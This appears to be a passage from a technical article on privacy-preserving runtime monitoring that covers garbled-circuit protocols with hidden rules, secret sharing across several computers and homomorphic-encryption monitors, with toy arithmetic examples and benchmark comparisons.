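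In the standard order, the proof replaces tables from inputs to outputs. When it reaches a gate, the tables before it are already fake and no longer contain the missing input labels, so these labels appear only as keys. The same holds across rounds if the proof finishes each round before starting the next. Karimi's thesis lists the replacements from outputs to inputs. In that order, an earlier table may still contain the missing label, so the step does not follow as written. Henzinger and colleagues use the standard order, but they cover only one round in detail and call the extension to several rounds routine. The thesis explains that extension more fully, and its reasoning also works with the standard order.

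With c gates and ℓ rounds, the proof makes c · ℓ replacements. If each replacement gives a test an advantage of at most ε, the total advantage is at most c · ℓ · ε, plus a small amount for the oblivious transfers. In practice, this bound stays small even over a very large number of rounds. For example, checking a circuit of 100,000 gates every second for a century multiplies ε by about 2^48, so if ε were 2^(−128), c · ℓ · ε would be about 2^(−80).

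The prototype does not fully meet the theorem's assumption that encryption resists chosen-plaintext attacks. Henzinger and colleagues encrypt a label by hashing the two keys together and XORing the result with the padded label, so the same keys and label always give the same ciphertext. Encryption has to be randomised to resist these attacks, because otherwise an attacker could have both candidate messages encrypted and check which result matches the ciphertext they were given.

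This becomes a practical problem if two different gates have the same pair of input wires. Rows with the same keys then use the same hash value, and XORing the two rows cancels it, leaving the XOR of two labels. A Monitor that already holds one of those labels can compute the other, which may be a label it should not have. Adders are a typical case, because the sum and the carry are different functions of the same two bits. In circuits made only of NAND gates, two gates with the same inputs would be duplicates, which circuit-design software normally merges. The risk is therefore greatest for anyone who mixes gate types to make the circuit smaller. Including the gate number in the hash would give each of these rows its own hash value.

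## When the rule is secret too: hiding the circuit from the system

To garble a circuit, the System needs to know how the gates connect. If the output of gate 3 feeds gate 7, the System must use the same pair of labels in both places, because the Monitor uses the label it finds in gate 3's table as a key to gate 7's table. If the rule is secret, the System doesn't know which labels to repeat.

Swapping the roles doesn't help. If the Monitor garbled its own rule and the System evaluated it, the System would learn the wiring, because the evaluator has to know which label to try on which table.

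### Computing a function that only one side knows

Cryptographers call this task *private function evaluation*. One party holds a function, the other holds an input, and they compute the result without revealing the function or the input to each other. *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical* (Holz, Kiss and colleagues, 2020) mentions credit checks and customer-specific insurance tariffs as uses.

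One solution is a *universal circuit*, a fixed public circuit that takes the description of another circuit as part of its input and computes whatever that circuit would compute. The description can then be kept secret like any other private input. The Open Specification Protocol could hide a rule this way without modification. The Monitor would put the description of its rule into the starting state μ[1], and the universal circuit would copy it unchanged from round to round, like the secret message limit T.

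The drawback is that a universal circuit for rules of up to c gates needs on the order of c log c gates. *Making Private Function Evaluation Safer, Faster, and Simpler* (Liu, Wang and Yiu, 2022) puts the constant factor at more than 12 for the best construction. For a rule of 7,127 gates, one of the test cases below, the leading term alone comes to about 1.1 million gates.

In 2011, Katz and Malka, in *Constant-Round Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity*, avoided universal circuits by letting one party make the gates and the other connect them in secret. Applied to monitoring, their protocol takes three messages:

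1. The System draws a pair of labels for every circuit input and every gate output. It encrypts the labels and sends them to the Monitor.
2. For each gate input, the Monitor takes the encrypted pair from the wire that feeds it and changes each label x into a·x + b, where a and b are secret random numbers. The encryption allows this without decrypting. The Monitor sends back the results.
3. The System decrypts them and sees what look like unrelated random numbers. It uses them as the input labels of the gates, garbles each gate and sends the tables.

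When the Monitor finds a label x in one table, it computes a·x + b itself to get the key to the next table. The work grows in proportion to the number of gates, but it uses public-key operations, which are much slower than the hashing in an ordinary garbled circuit. According to Holz and colleagues, people therefore believed such protocols were less efficient than universal circuits, until Holz's team optimised Katz and Malka's design. Liu and colleagues report that an implementation of the design beat the best universal-circuit protocol on private circuits of a million gates, by a factor of about 3.3 on a local network and 7 on a wide-area one.

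Katz and Malka's labels work for only one evaluation, so a Monitor would have to reconnect the circuit each time it checked the System. Liu and colleagues solve this problem with an idea from an earlier protocol for semi-honest parties. The parties connect the circuit once, and the data holder can then make fresh labels for any number of evaluations. However, no hidden state carries over from one evaluation to the next.

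*Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports any number of parties, with overhead proportional to that number. It also supports arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply whole numbers. These could suit rules about counts and totals, since a Boolean circuit has to break every addition into operations on single bits.

### The Hidden Specification Protocol

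Henzinger and colleagues add the missing state to the method of Liu and colleagues and call the result the *Hidden Specification Protocol*. The System has to know what a gate computes in order to garble it, so a mixture of gate types would reveal something about the rule. The protocol therefore uses only NAND gates, which leaves the wiring as the only secret.

This makes circuits larger. The rule about the agent and the private file, for example, grows from three gates to eight when written with NAND gates in the obvious way. In the experiments of Henzinger and colleagues, allowing all basic gate types halved the number of gates on average. They suggest publishing how many gates of each type the rule has, which would achieve some of this reduction while keeping the wiring secret.

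In the protocol, an *outgoing wire* is either an input of the whole circuit or the output of a gate, and an *incoming wire* is one of a gate's two inputs. Each incoming wire gets its value from exactly one outgoing wire, but an outgoing wire can feed several incoming wires or none.

All labels except the flag's come from powers of elements of a mathematical group, as in the oblivious transfer protocol of Bellare and Micali. The number of elements, q, is prime, so the powers of any element other than 1 run through the whole group. The parties set up the circuit once:

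1. The Monitor picks a random group element g_j for each outgoing wire j. The wires that carry the new state out of the circuit get the same elements as the wires that carry the old state in. The flag wire gets none.
2. The Monitor picks a secret random exponent t_i for each incoming wire i. If outgoing wire j feeds this wire, the Monitor computes h_i = g_j^(t_i).
3. The Monitor sends the System both lists of group elements. It keeps the exponents to itself, along with the record of which wire feeds which.

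The Monitor gets the labels for its starting state by oblivious transfer, as in the open protocol. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The System takes two secret exponents, α0 for the bit value 0 and α1 for the value 1. In round 1 it draws them at random. It also draws two new exponents, β0 and β1, for the state at the end of the round.
2. The System computes the labels of each outgoing wire j as g_j^(α0) and g_j^(α1). For the new state it uses β0 and β1 instead, and for the flag it picks two random elements.
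3. The System computes the labels of each incoming wire i as h_i^(α0) and h_i^(α1).
4. The System garbles every NAND gate with these labels. It sends the tables, one label for each bit of σ[r] and both flag labels.
5. The Monitor works through the circuit. Whenever it has the label of an outgoing wire, it raises the label to the power t_i to get the label of each incoming wire i that the outgoing wire feeds.
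6. The System uses β0 and β1 as α0 and α1 in the next round.

The fifth step works because the order of two exponents doesn't matter:

(g^a)^t = (g^t)^a

The Monitor holds g^a, where a is either α0 or α1, and raises it to the power t. The System started from g^t and raised it to the power a. Both get the same label, although the System doesn't know t and the Monitor doesn't know a.

The last step carries the state forward. At the end of a round, the Monitor holds either g_i^(β0) or g_i^(β1) for state bit i. These two values are the labels for the same bit at the start of the next round's circuit. The System therefore only needs to store two exponents, however many bits of state the rule has.

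The separate exponents also fix a weakness in the open protocol's prototype, where two gates with the same pair of input wires used the same hash value. Here each gate input has its own exponent t_i, so two gates have different keys even if the same two wires feed them.

### One connection worked out modulo 23

In a small example, the group consists of the 11 different remainders that powers of 2 leave after division by 23. Suppose the Monitor picks g = 2 for an outgoing wire and t = 3 for the incoming wire it feeds. The Monitor sends g = 2 and g^t = 2^3 = 8 to the System. The System chooses the exponents 4 for the bit 0 and 7 for the bit 1.

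| | Bit 0 | Bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the outgoing wire | 2^4 = 16 | 2^7 = 13 |
| Label of the incoming wire, as the System computes it | 8^4 = 2 | 8^7 = 12 |
| Label of the incoming wire, as the Monitor computes it | 16^3 = 2 | 13^3 = 12 |

If the wire carries a 1, the Monitor finds the label 13 and converts it to 12, the key the System used for the next gate. The Monitor never sees 16 or 2, and it doesn't know that 13 stands for 1.

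Suppose the circuit has another outgoing wire, with the element 9. The System sees 2 and 9 on the list of outgoing wires and 8 on the list of incoming wires. The wire that feeds the gate could be the first, because 2^3 = 8, or the second, because 9^5 = 8. The Monitor chose its exponent at random, so both are equally likely.

### What the Diffie-Hellman assumption protects

The security theorem for this protocol needs everything that the theorem for the open protocol needed, plus the *decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption*. Suppose someone knows the group elements g, g^a and g^b but not the exponents a and b. The assumption says that no efficient test can then distinguish g^(ab) from a random group element g^c. Formally, the triples

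(g^a, g^b, g^(ab)) and (g^a, g^b, g^c)

are computationally indistinguishable when a, b and c are random.

The assumption fails in some groups. For example, the numbers from 1 to 22 form a group under multiplication modulo 23, but half of them are squares, and it is easy to check which. If g is not a square, checking whether a power of g is a square reveals whether its exponent is even or odd. Since ab is odd only if a and b both are, an attacker could often rule out a false g^(ab). The prototype avoids this by using only the squares modulo a prime p for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. The toy example does the same, with p = 23 and 11 squares.

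Henzinger and colleagues use the assumption to argue that the System cannot find the wiring. The elements on the incoming list are powers of elements on the outgoing list, but under the assumption they look like new random elements, so the System cannot match the two lists.

The wiring is even safer than this argument suggests. As we saw with the element 8, a random power of any element other than 1 is equally likely to be any element of the group. The incoming list therefore has the same distribution whatever the wiring is, so even unlimited computing power would not help the System learn the wiring. Katz and Malka note that their protocol hides the circuit in a similarly strong sense.

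The secrecy of the System's outputs depends on the Diffie-Hellman assumption. Within a round, the System uses the same two exponents for nearly all wires. The Monitor holds one label for each wire, and it must not be able to tell whether two labels have the same exponent, because that would show whether the two wires carry the same bit. Deciding whether two labels share an exponent is the Diffie-Hellman problem. A large quantum computer could therefore expose the System's outputs, but the messages to the System would still not reveal the Monitor's rule.

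This protection also depends on how the Monitor picks its group elements. In the toy example, 9 = 2^5. If the Monitor knows this and holds the label 16 for the first wire, it can compute 16^5 = 6, the second wire's label for the same bit. If its label for the second wire is 6, the two bits are equal, and if it is 4, they differ. The Monitor also knows the starting state, so it knows the value of at least one wire. By comparing the other wires with that one, it could read every bit of the System's output, including bits that the rule never uses.

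A Monitor would know such relations if it made its elements by raising a fixed number to random powers. According to Karimi's thesis, the prototype produces random group elements by raising 4 to a random exponent. If the elements for the wires come from this routine, a semi-honest Monitor can read the outputs, because its view includes its own random choices. A simple fix is for the Monitor to square random numbers modulo p, which gives random group elements without revealing how they are related. Alternatively, the System can choose the elements, as the data holder does in the protocol of Liu and colleagues.

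The prototype has another weakness, which the thesis acknowledges. It draws the exponents from an ordinary random number generator seeded with the time, and a note in the code says to replace the generator before real use. Someone who guessed the seed could reproduce the other party's secret exponents.

### What the System still knows

The System doesn't learn how the gates connect or which parts of its output the rule reads. It has to supply a label for every bit of σ[r], and it can't tell which labels the Monitor uses. In the open protocol, the System can see from the circuit that a rule reads, say, only the *send* bit.

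The System does know:

- the number of gates
- the number of state bits, from the number of oblivious transfers
- the number of rounds and the flag in each round, from the Monitor's replies

The gate count could reveal the rule if the System has a short list of candidates. For example, if the regulator's three possible checks had 90, 400 and 7,000 gates, the count would show which one it was running. Katz and Malka suggest adding dummy gates, whose outputs are unused, until the circuit reaches an agreed size. The System then learns only an upper limit on the number of real gates. But dummy gates take as much work to garble as real ones, so every check would take as much work as the 7,000-gate one.

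The replies reveal more about the rule over time, because the System knows its own outputs and can collect examples of what passes and what does not. It may guess parts of the rule from these examples. The System also cannot tell whether the secret rule is a proper safety check or a way of extracting its data, a danger that Katz and Malka illustrate with the function f(x) = x.

### Tests with doors and locks

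Henzinger and colleagues tested their protocols mainly on two invented monitoring tasks. In one, an office building has two types of employee, A and B, and the rule is that the type B employees inside must never outnumber those of type A. In every round, each outside door reports four numbers, the entries and exits for each type since the last round. The specification state is two running counts. With 10 doors and 16-bit numbers, the System's output is 640 bits per round, the state is 32 bits and the circuit has 7,127 gates. The largest version, with 30 doors and 32-bit numbers, has 3,840 bits of output and 42,145 gates.

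The other task is the rule about locks in a parallel program, which forbids locking or unlocking the same lock twice in a row. Each lock adds two bits to the output, for "lock", "unlock" or "skip", and one bit to the state. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 locks, which required 1,705 to 18,959 gates. They also ran three small rules from earlier work by Banno and colleagues. Two concern blood glucose, and the third counts the ones in the input modulo 500.

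They used a personal computer with an Intel Core i5-1235U processor and 16 GB of memory. The System and the Monitor ran as separate processes on the same machine, so the results include no network delay. The table gives the time for one round of the Hidden Specification Protocol with a security parameter of 1,024 bits, which is the length of the prime p.

| Rule | Gates | Seconds per round | Milliseconds per gate |
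|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose, smaller rule | 89 | 0.23 | 2.6 |
| Blood glucose, larger rule | 118 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| Counting ones modulo 500 | 146 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| 300 locks | 5,700 | 19.96 | 3.5 |
| 10 doors | 7,127 | 18.94 | 2.7 |

The time is roughly proportional to the number of gates, although the lock rule took longer than the door rule despite having fewer gates. Henzinger and colleagues conclude that their protocols are feasible for circuits on the order of 100,000 gates. At 2.7 milliseconds per gate, such a circuit would take about four and a half minutes per round. That is fast enough for a bank that reports once a day, but a metro system that reports every second could use a rule of at most about 370 gates. The agent's rule, with eight gates, would take a few hundredths of a second.

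These figures are somewhat optimistic because a 1,024-bit prime now offers low security. Henzinger and colleagues describe 1,024 bits or more as the industrial standard, but common guidelines now set a minimum of 112 bits of security, which means the best known attack takes about 2^112 steps. According to Karimi's thesis, that requires a prime of about 2,048 bits. Doubling the length of the numbers makes an exponentiation roughly six to eight times slower, so the 10-door rule would probably take around two minutes per round. In the thesis, a single round can take more than half an hour with the largest circuits and parameters.

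Keeping the rule secret accounts for most of this running time. When both parties knew the rule, even the 42,145-gate version took at most about 45 seconds per round with 4,096-bit labels. Labels in the open protocol are just random strings, for which 128 bits are normally enough, so these tests overstate the time an open rule would take in practice.

The messages are also large. With the encoding described in the thesis, checking 640 bits of data against the 10-door rule takes a message of about 10 megabytes in every round. Half of this is avoidable, because the prototype sends its numbers as text. The thesis calls network delay, at 1 to 100 milliseconds per round trip, negligible next to the computing time, but sending messages this large over a slow connection could take much longer than 100 milliseconds.

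### Why the size of the rule matters more than the size of the data

A large system may produce far more data than a given rule needs. To test this case, Henzinger and colleagues added inside doors to the building. The System reported on all doors in every round, but the rule still depended only on the outside doors, so the circuit stayed the same. As the output grew to up to about 17,500 bits, the time per round rose only slightly. The messages grew more noticeably, because the System sends a label for every bit, whether or not the rule uses it.

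The number of exponentiations explains the result. A typical gate takes eight per round. The System does six of them, computing two labels for the gate's output and two for each of its two inputs, and the Monitor does the other two, converting one label for each input. An extra bit of data that the rule ignores takes only one exponentiation, for the label the System sends. By this count, increasing the output of the 10-door building from 640 to 17,500 bits multiplies the data by 27 but adds less than a third to the work. For the largest rule, the same increase in data would barely change the total work.

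A secret rule is therefore most practical when it is a small check on a large system, and the best way to save time is to simplify the rule. Henzinger and colleagues suggest accepting an approximate rule if its circuit is much smaller, even if it misses some violations or raises some false alarms.

The exponentiations could also be faster. In the 10-door test at 1,024 bits, each one works out at about a third of a millisecond. For their own protocol, Katz and Malka proposed using elliptic curves and methods for raising a fixed element to many different powers. Elliptic curves give the same security with much shorter numbers. Both ideas suit monitoring, because the group elements stay the same from round to round and only the exponents change. The System could also garble many gates in parallel, but the Monitor can do less in parallel because it can open a gate only after it has the labels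 from the gates before it.

Henzinger and colleagues did not test a universal circuit, which might be competitive for small rules. For the 10-door rule, it would need about 150 times as many gates, but each gate would take a few hashes, at around a microsecond each on a modern processor, instead of eight exponentiations. The computing time could therefore be similar or even shorter. The messages would be several times larger, so the better choice would depend on whether the parties have more computing power or bandwidth to spare.

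## Splitting the monitor among several computers

Hiding the rule is slow mainly because the System has to garble a circuit that it cannot see. The Monitor could evaluate its own rule much faster, but it would need the System's outputs. In *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring*, Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by dividing the Monitor among several computers. Each computer knows the rule and receives a random-looking piece of every output, and together they evaluate the rule on the pieces. In most of their tests, a round takes a fraction of a second, but the System has to trust the computers not to combine their pieces.

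### Adding numbers nobody can see

Splitting data in this way is called *secret sharing*, and the pieces are *shares*. Suppose the agent from the earlier example may also buy things, up to a total of 10 dollars. In every round, its owner reports the quantity and price of what it bought. The specification state is the total so far, which is 5 dollars. In the current round, the agent buys 2 items at 4 dollars each, so the total rises to 13 dollars and the Monitor should raise the flag. None of the Monitor's three computers should learn any of these amounts.

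In *additive sharing*, the shares add up to the secret. This example uses remainders after division by 16 to keep the numbers small. To share the total of 5, its holder picks two random numbers, say 12 and 7. The third must then be 2, because 12 + 7 + 2 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 5. Each computer gets one share. Two computers that compare their shares learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one value of the missing share that fits.

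If the computers hold shares of two numbers, each computer can add its own two shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Each computer can also multiply its share by a number that everyone knows. The computers can therefore keep a weighted running total without sending each other anything.

Multiplication is harder. If x = x1 + x2 + x3 and y = y1 + y2 + y3, the product xy contains terms such as x1 · y2, and no computer has both x1 and y2.

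### One multiplication with a Beaver triple

The standard solution is a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. The computers prepare shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. This is a *Beaver triple*, and no computer knows the three numbers themselves. To multiply x by y, the computers proceed as follows:

1. Each computer subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
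2. The computers send each other the results and add them up. Everyone now knows e = x − a and f = y − b.
3. Each computer takes its share of c and adds e times its share of b and f times its share of a. One of them also adds e · f.

The results are shares of the product, because

xy = (a + e)(b + f) = c + e · b + f · a + e · f

The table shows this for a quantity of 2 and a price of 4, with a = 7 and b = 13. The product of a and b is 91, which leaves a remainder of 11.

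| | Value | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity x | 2 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Price y | 4 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| a | 7 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| b | 13 | 14 | 2 | 13 |
| c | 11 | 1 | 15 | 11 |
| e = x − a | 11 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| f = y − b | 7 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Product xy | 8 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

Computer 1, for example, calculates 1 + 11 · 14 + 7 · 5 + 11 · 7 = 267, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 16. The computers then add their shares of the product to their shares of the old total (12, 7 and 2), which gives them 7, 2 and 4 as shares of the new total, 13.

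Everyone sees e and f, but these values reveal nothing about x and y because a and b are random. In lecture slides, Orlandi (2018) compares e and f to one-time pad encryptions of the inputs. As with a one-time pad, the computers must not use a triple twice. If they used the same a for two quantities, the difference between the two values of e would equal the difference between the quantities.

The triples do not depend on the data, so the computers can prepare them before a round starts. Orlandi describes this preparation as the slow part, because it typically uses public-key cryptography, while the multiplication itself is about ten times faster. His slides split values between just two parties, so Karimi (2026) is too strict in ruling out secret sharing for a single Monitor on the grounds that it requires three or more. However, two parties need public-key methods for the triples and would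 have to exchange messages several times per round.

### Shares that lie on a line

The experiments use a different method, *Shamir sharing*, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The secret is the value of a random polynomial at 0, and each computer gets the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. The calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, which is 11 in this example.

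To split a price of 4 among three computers, we pick a random slope, say 5, and work modulo 11. The line 4 + 5z has the values 9, 3 and 8 at z = 1, 2 and 3, and each computer gets one of these values as its share. Computers 1 and 2 can together recover the price by computing 2 · 9 − 3 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11. One share alone reveals nothing about the price, because a line through that point can have any value at z = 0.

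Suppose the quantity 2 is shared using the line 2 + z, so the shares are 3, 4 and 5. Each computer multiplies its two shares, and the results are 5, 1 and 7. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so these results lie on a parabola whose value at 0 is the product, 8. Three points determine a parabola, so the computers could recover the product by calculating 3 · 5 − 3 · 1 + 7 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11.

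Combining their results openly would reveal the secret product, so each computer splits its own result into shares on a new random line and sends the others their shares. Every computer then combines the three shares it has, using the same weights of 3, −3 and 1. The computers now hold shares of 8 that lie on a line again, ready for the next multiplication. This takes one exchange of messages and needs no triple.

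### Converting numbers into bits

*Boolean sharing* splits a secret bit into several bits whose XOR equals the secret. For example, 1 could become 0, 1 and 0, while 0 could become 1, 1 and 0. To compute the XOR of these two secrets, each computer XORs its own two shares, which gives 1, 0 and 0, a sharing of 1. NOT needs no interaction either, because one computer can flip its share. AND is multiplication for bits, so it does require the computers to interact. This format suits the rule about the agent and the private file, which consists only of logical operations.

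The spending rule needs both formats. Adding and multiplying are easiest with numbers, but the shares 7, 2 and 4 do not show whether the total is above 10. To compare the two, the computers first convert the total into shared bits:

1. They prepare a random number r that they hold in both formats, as shares of the number and as shares of each of its bits. Suppose r is 6, or 0110 in binary.
2. They add r to the total and reveal the result, 13 + 6 = 19, which leaves 3. This says nothing about the total, because r is random and nobody knows it.
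3. They subtract the shared bits of r from 3, or 0011. The result is 1101, which is 13, but they hold it only as shares.
4. They compare these bits with the limit, 1010, from the left. The first bits are equal, and the second bit of the total is larger, so the flag is 1.

The last two steps contain AND operations, some of which have to wait for the results of others. According to Karimi and colleagues, the number of exchanges needed to compare n-bit numbers grows with the logarithm of n. In their model, only comparisons require conversion, so the amount of conversion a rule needs depends on how many comparisons it contains.

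### One round of the distributed protocol

Before monitoring starts, the System and the Monitor agree on a sharing format, and the Monitor's computers take shares of the starting state. Each round then has three steps:

1. The System splits σ[r] into shares and sends one to each computer over a private channel.
2. The computers evaluate the rule on their shares of σ[r] and μ[r]. They now hold shares of the flag and of μ[r+1].
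3. They put together their shares of the flag, and nothing else. If it is 1, they report a violation and stop. If it is 0, they keep their shares of μ[r+1] for the next round.

The System still sends its data only once per round, but the Monitor's computers must now exchange messages with each other. The System does very little work and no longer learns the number of gates, because it does not take part in evaluating the rule. The number of rounds is also unlimited, because properly random shares give an attacker no advantage that could build up from round to round.

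Karimi and colleagues' program template differs from this description in two ways. It sends the flag to the System and contains no instruction that reveals it to the Monitor, although adding one would be a small change. It also continues after a violation and restores the old state, so in the spending example the total would go back to 5 dollars, as if the purchase had never happened. Restoring the total makes sense if the check blocks the purchase, but not if the check only observes it.

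### Results with three computers

Karimi and colleagues built the protocol with MP-SPDZ, described on its *Getting Started* page as software for benchmarking secure computation. The Monitor consisted of three computers, and the shares were elements of a 128-bit field, except in the blood-sugar test.

They reused the rules about doors and locks from the earlier experiments and added a geofence for a president's car. Each round, the System reports how far the car has moved, and the car must stay inside a sphere that grows steadily to a maximum size. Checking this rule requires squaring coordinates, which takes many gates in a Boolean circuit but only one multiplication per coordinate here. The largest version uses 1,024 dimensions to test the arithmetic rather than to model a real car. The fourth rule caps a patient's blood sugar at 200 over a set period.

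| Rule | Seconds per round | Data in megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doors | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| 100 doors | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 doors | 0.177 | 0.583 |
| 100 locks | 0.161 | 0.357 |
| 300 locks | 0.432 | 1.070 |
| 1,000 locks | 1.270 | 3.564 |
| Geofence, 4 dimensions | 0.063 | 0.956 |
| Geofence, 1,024 dimensions | 0.176 | 25.592 |
| Blood sugar | 0.078 | 0.002 |

Increasing the number of doors a hundredfold made each round only 2.5 times longer. The rule adds up all entries and exits, which takes little computation, and then makes a single comparison. Most of the time went into input, output and coordination. The 10-door rule also needed several hundred times less data than in the Hidden Specification Protocol, where each round required a message of about 10 megabytes.

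Locks are slower because the rule has to check each one separately. For each lock, the implementation tests whether a 128-bit number is zero, which takes 127 AND operations on shared bits. A request to a lock has only two bits, and the Boolean circuit in the earlier experiments used about 19 gates per lock, so the rule would probably run faster if the System shared its requests as bits from the start.

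### How much faster is it?

Karimi and colleagues report that their protocol is 100 to 250 times faster than the earlier one for doors and 14 to 112 times faster for locks. They summarise this as an improvement of two to three orders of magnitude. The ranges seem to come from dividing a single time for the earlier protocol, 18 seconds, by the shortest and longest times for the new one. If so, the factor of 100 comes from comparing the old protocol on 10 doors with the new one on 1,000.

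They also say that the earlier time was for a security parameter of 1,536 bits, but in the table that Henzinger and colleagues published, the 18.94 seconds for 10 doors and 19.96 seconds for 300 locks are for 1,024 bits. On the same tasks at that setting, the new protocol is about 270 times faster for the doors and 46 times faster for the locks, which falls short of two orders of magnitude for the locks. The old protocol would be slower at the 2,048 bits that current guidelines call for, and the speed-up would probably be around 1,600 to 2,200 times for the doors and 280 to 370 times for the locks.

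The comparison is also rough because Henzinger and colleagues ran their own prototype on a personal computer, while Karimi and colleagues used an established framework and do not report their hardware or network. Keller explains in *MP-SPDZ* that the framework offers 30 protocol variants behind one programming interface, which makes it much easier to compare the overhead of different security models. Some of these variants use garbled circuits, so a fairer test of at least the open-rule case would be possible.

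Such a test would probably show a much smaller difference. With a public rule and 128-bit labels, garbling and evaluating the 7,127 gates of the 10-door rule takes roughly 57,000 hashes. At a microsecond each, that is about 0.06 seconds, no longer than a round with three computers. Splitting the Monitor therefore helps mainly when the rule is secret.

### How many computers have to be honest

Karimi and colleagues assume in some places, including their theorems, that at least one computer is honest, and in others that a majority are. At one point they treat these assumptions as equivalent, but with three computers, the first allows two to collude and the second allows only one to be corrupt. The experiments use the weaker protection, with shares that are safe only if no two computers pool their information.

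Multiplication limits how many colluding computers Shamir sharing can tolerate. To protect a secret from two colluding computers, it needs a parabola instead of a line. Multiplying two parabolas gives a polynomial of degree 4, which takes five points to determine, but three computers hold only three. In general, protecting against t colluding computers this way takes at least 2t + 1 computers, so five computers could tolerate two colluders.

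In the tested version, two colluding computers can reconstruct everything the System has shared, just as the shares 9 and 3 revealed the price of 4. They would learn every output and every specification state, including those from past rounds if they had kept their shares. They could do this years later by comparing files, and the protocol would not detect it. A single Monitor in the garbled-circuit protocols can also store everything it receives, but it would have to break the encryption to read the outputs. Deleting old shares after each round would limit the damage, provided the computers actually do so.

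Beaver triples can preserve privacy among three computers even if two of them collude, but someone has to make the triples. The computers could make them using public-key cryptography, but this is slower and wouldn't protect privacy against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The System could also make them, since it already knows its own outputs and is not one of the Monitor's computers. However, it would then learn roughly how many multiplications the rule contains, and a dishonest System could change the verdict by supplying false triples.

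Even with an honest majority, privacy against an attacker with unlimited computing power depends on the security of the communication channels. The implementation protects these channels with TLS, the encryption used for websites. An eavesdropper who recorded the traffic to two of the computers and later broke TLS could reconstruct the outputs, even if none of the computers colluded.

### Who could run the three computers

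Karimi and colleagues do not discuss who would operate the computers. For a bank, the regulator, an auditing firm and a university could each run one. Three servers in the regulator's data centre would offer little protection, because one administrator could read all the shares. The same problem arises if the three operators rent machines from the same cloud provider, or if one court can order two of them to hand over their data.

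Choosing the operators is harder when the rule is secret. Every computer stores the rule, so any operator could pass it on to the bank. The bank would like operators it trusts with its data, while the regulator needs operators that are not too close to the bank. The regulator could hide the rule from them by splitting its description into secret shares and having the computers evaluate a universal circuit, but this would make each round slower.

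Independent operators would probably also be in different places, which adds network delay. Comparing two 128-bit numbers requires at least about seven consecutive exchanges. At 20 milliseconds each, these alone would take 0.14 seconds, twice as long as the whole round in the 10-door test.

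## Monitoring on encrypted data, where the system alone reads the verdict

A single server can check a trace without seeing it if the data stays encrypted. Banno and colleagues built such a monitor with fully homomorphic encryption. The System encrypts its outputs and sends them to a server that holds the secret rule. The server checks the encrypted data against the rule and returns an encrypted verdict, which only the System can read. This suits a patient who wants warnings from a glucose sensor without showing the readings to the company that owns the warning rule. It suits a regulator much less well, because the regulator can't read the verdict.

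### Computing with noisy numbers

A toy example shows how anyone can compute on data they can't decrypt. The System's secret key is the number 5, and all calculations use remainders after division by 64. To encrypt a bit, the System picks a random number a and a small error e. It computes b = 5a + e for a 0, or b = 5a + e + 32 for a 1, and the ciphertext is (a, b). To decrypt, it computes b − 5a and checks whether the result is closer to 0 or to 32.

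Suppose the System encrypts the bit 1 twice, as (11, 25) with an error of 2 and as (20, 7) with an error of 3. The server adds the two ciphertexts without the key and gets (31, 32). The System decrypts this by computing 32 − 155, which is 5 modulo 64. Since 5 is close to 0, the decrypted bit is 0, the XOR of the two original bits.

The errors, called *noise*, make the encryption secure. Without them, anyone with a few ciphertexts of known bits could work out the key. Real keys consist of hundreds of numbers, and cryptographers believe that recovering them from noisy equations is hard even for quantum computers.

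However, noise accumulates. In the example, the errors of 2 and 3 became an error of 5, and an error above 16 would flip the bit. To reduce the noise, the server uses *bootstrapping*. It runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This gives a new ciphertext of the same bit with a small, fixed amount of noise. By repeating this, the server can compute indefinitely, but bootstrapping is slow.

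Banno and colleagues use a scheme called TFHE, whose most useful operation is an encrypted choice. The server uses an encrypted bit to choose between two encrypted values, and gets an encryption of the chosen value without learning which one it was. The bit has to be in a special format that the result of a choice doesn't have. Converting a result into that format takes almost a thousand times as long as making a choice, so a fast algorithm has to avoid these conversions.

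### From a formula to an automaton

Banno and colleagues write rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "in every round from now on", X means "in the next round", and a U b means that b happens eventually and a holds in every round until then. The rule about the agent and the private file becomes

G((read AND NOT approve) → X NOT((NOT approve) U send))

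If the agent reads a private file and nobody approves in that round, then from the next round on it must not send a message before someone has approved.

Software translates the formula into an automaton, which here has three states. It starts in "clear" and moves to "pending" when the agent reads a file without approval. An approval takes it back to "clear", but a message sent while it is in "pending" takes it to "violated", where it stays.

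An automaton needs a separate state for every history it must distinguish. For example, if a rule forbids the agent from sending a message exactly ten rounds after reading a private file, the automaton must track which of the last ten rounds included such a read. This takes 2^10 = 1,024 states, plus one for a violation. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, or roughly 2^(2^n) for length n. The algorithms also process one bit at a time, so they need extra states for partly read outputs.

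### REVERSE and BLOCK

A normal program would follow the automaton from state to state. The server can't, because it can't read the data or the current state. *Leuvenshtein* (2025), a paper on comparing encrypted strings, notes that a program also can't branch on encrypted values. The server could keep the current state encrypted and use it to choose the next one, but this would require slow conversions at every bit.

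An earlier algorithm avoids the conversions by working from the last bit to the first. For each state, it keeps an encrypted record of whether the automaton would end in a violation if it started there and read the data processed so far. Each update selects among these records using only the System's own encrypted bits, which already have the right format. But the algorithm has to start from the last bit, which a monitor doesn't have while the trace is still growing.

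The first solution by Banno and colleagues, *REVERSE*, turns the automaton around instead:

1. Before monitoring starts, the server builds an automaton that gives the same verdicts when it reads each trace backwards.
2. The server stores one entry for each state of this automaton, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.
3. When a new data bit arrives, the server updates every entry. For a state q, it looks up which states q would move to on a 1 and on a 0, and the encrypted data bit chooses between their old entries.
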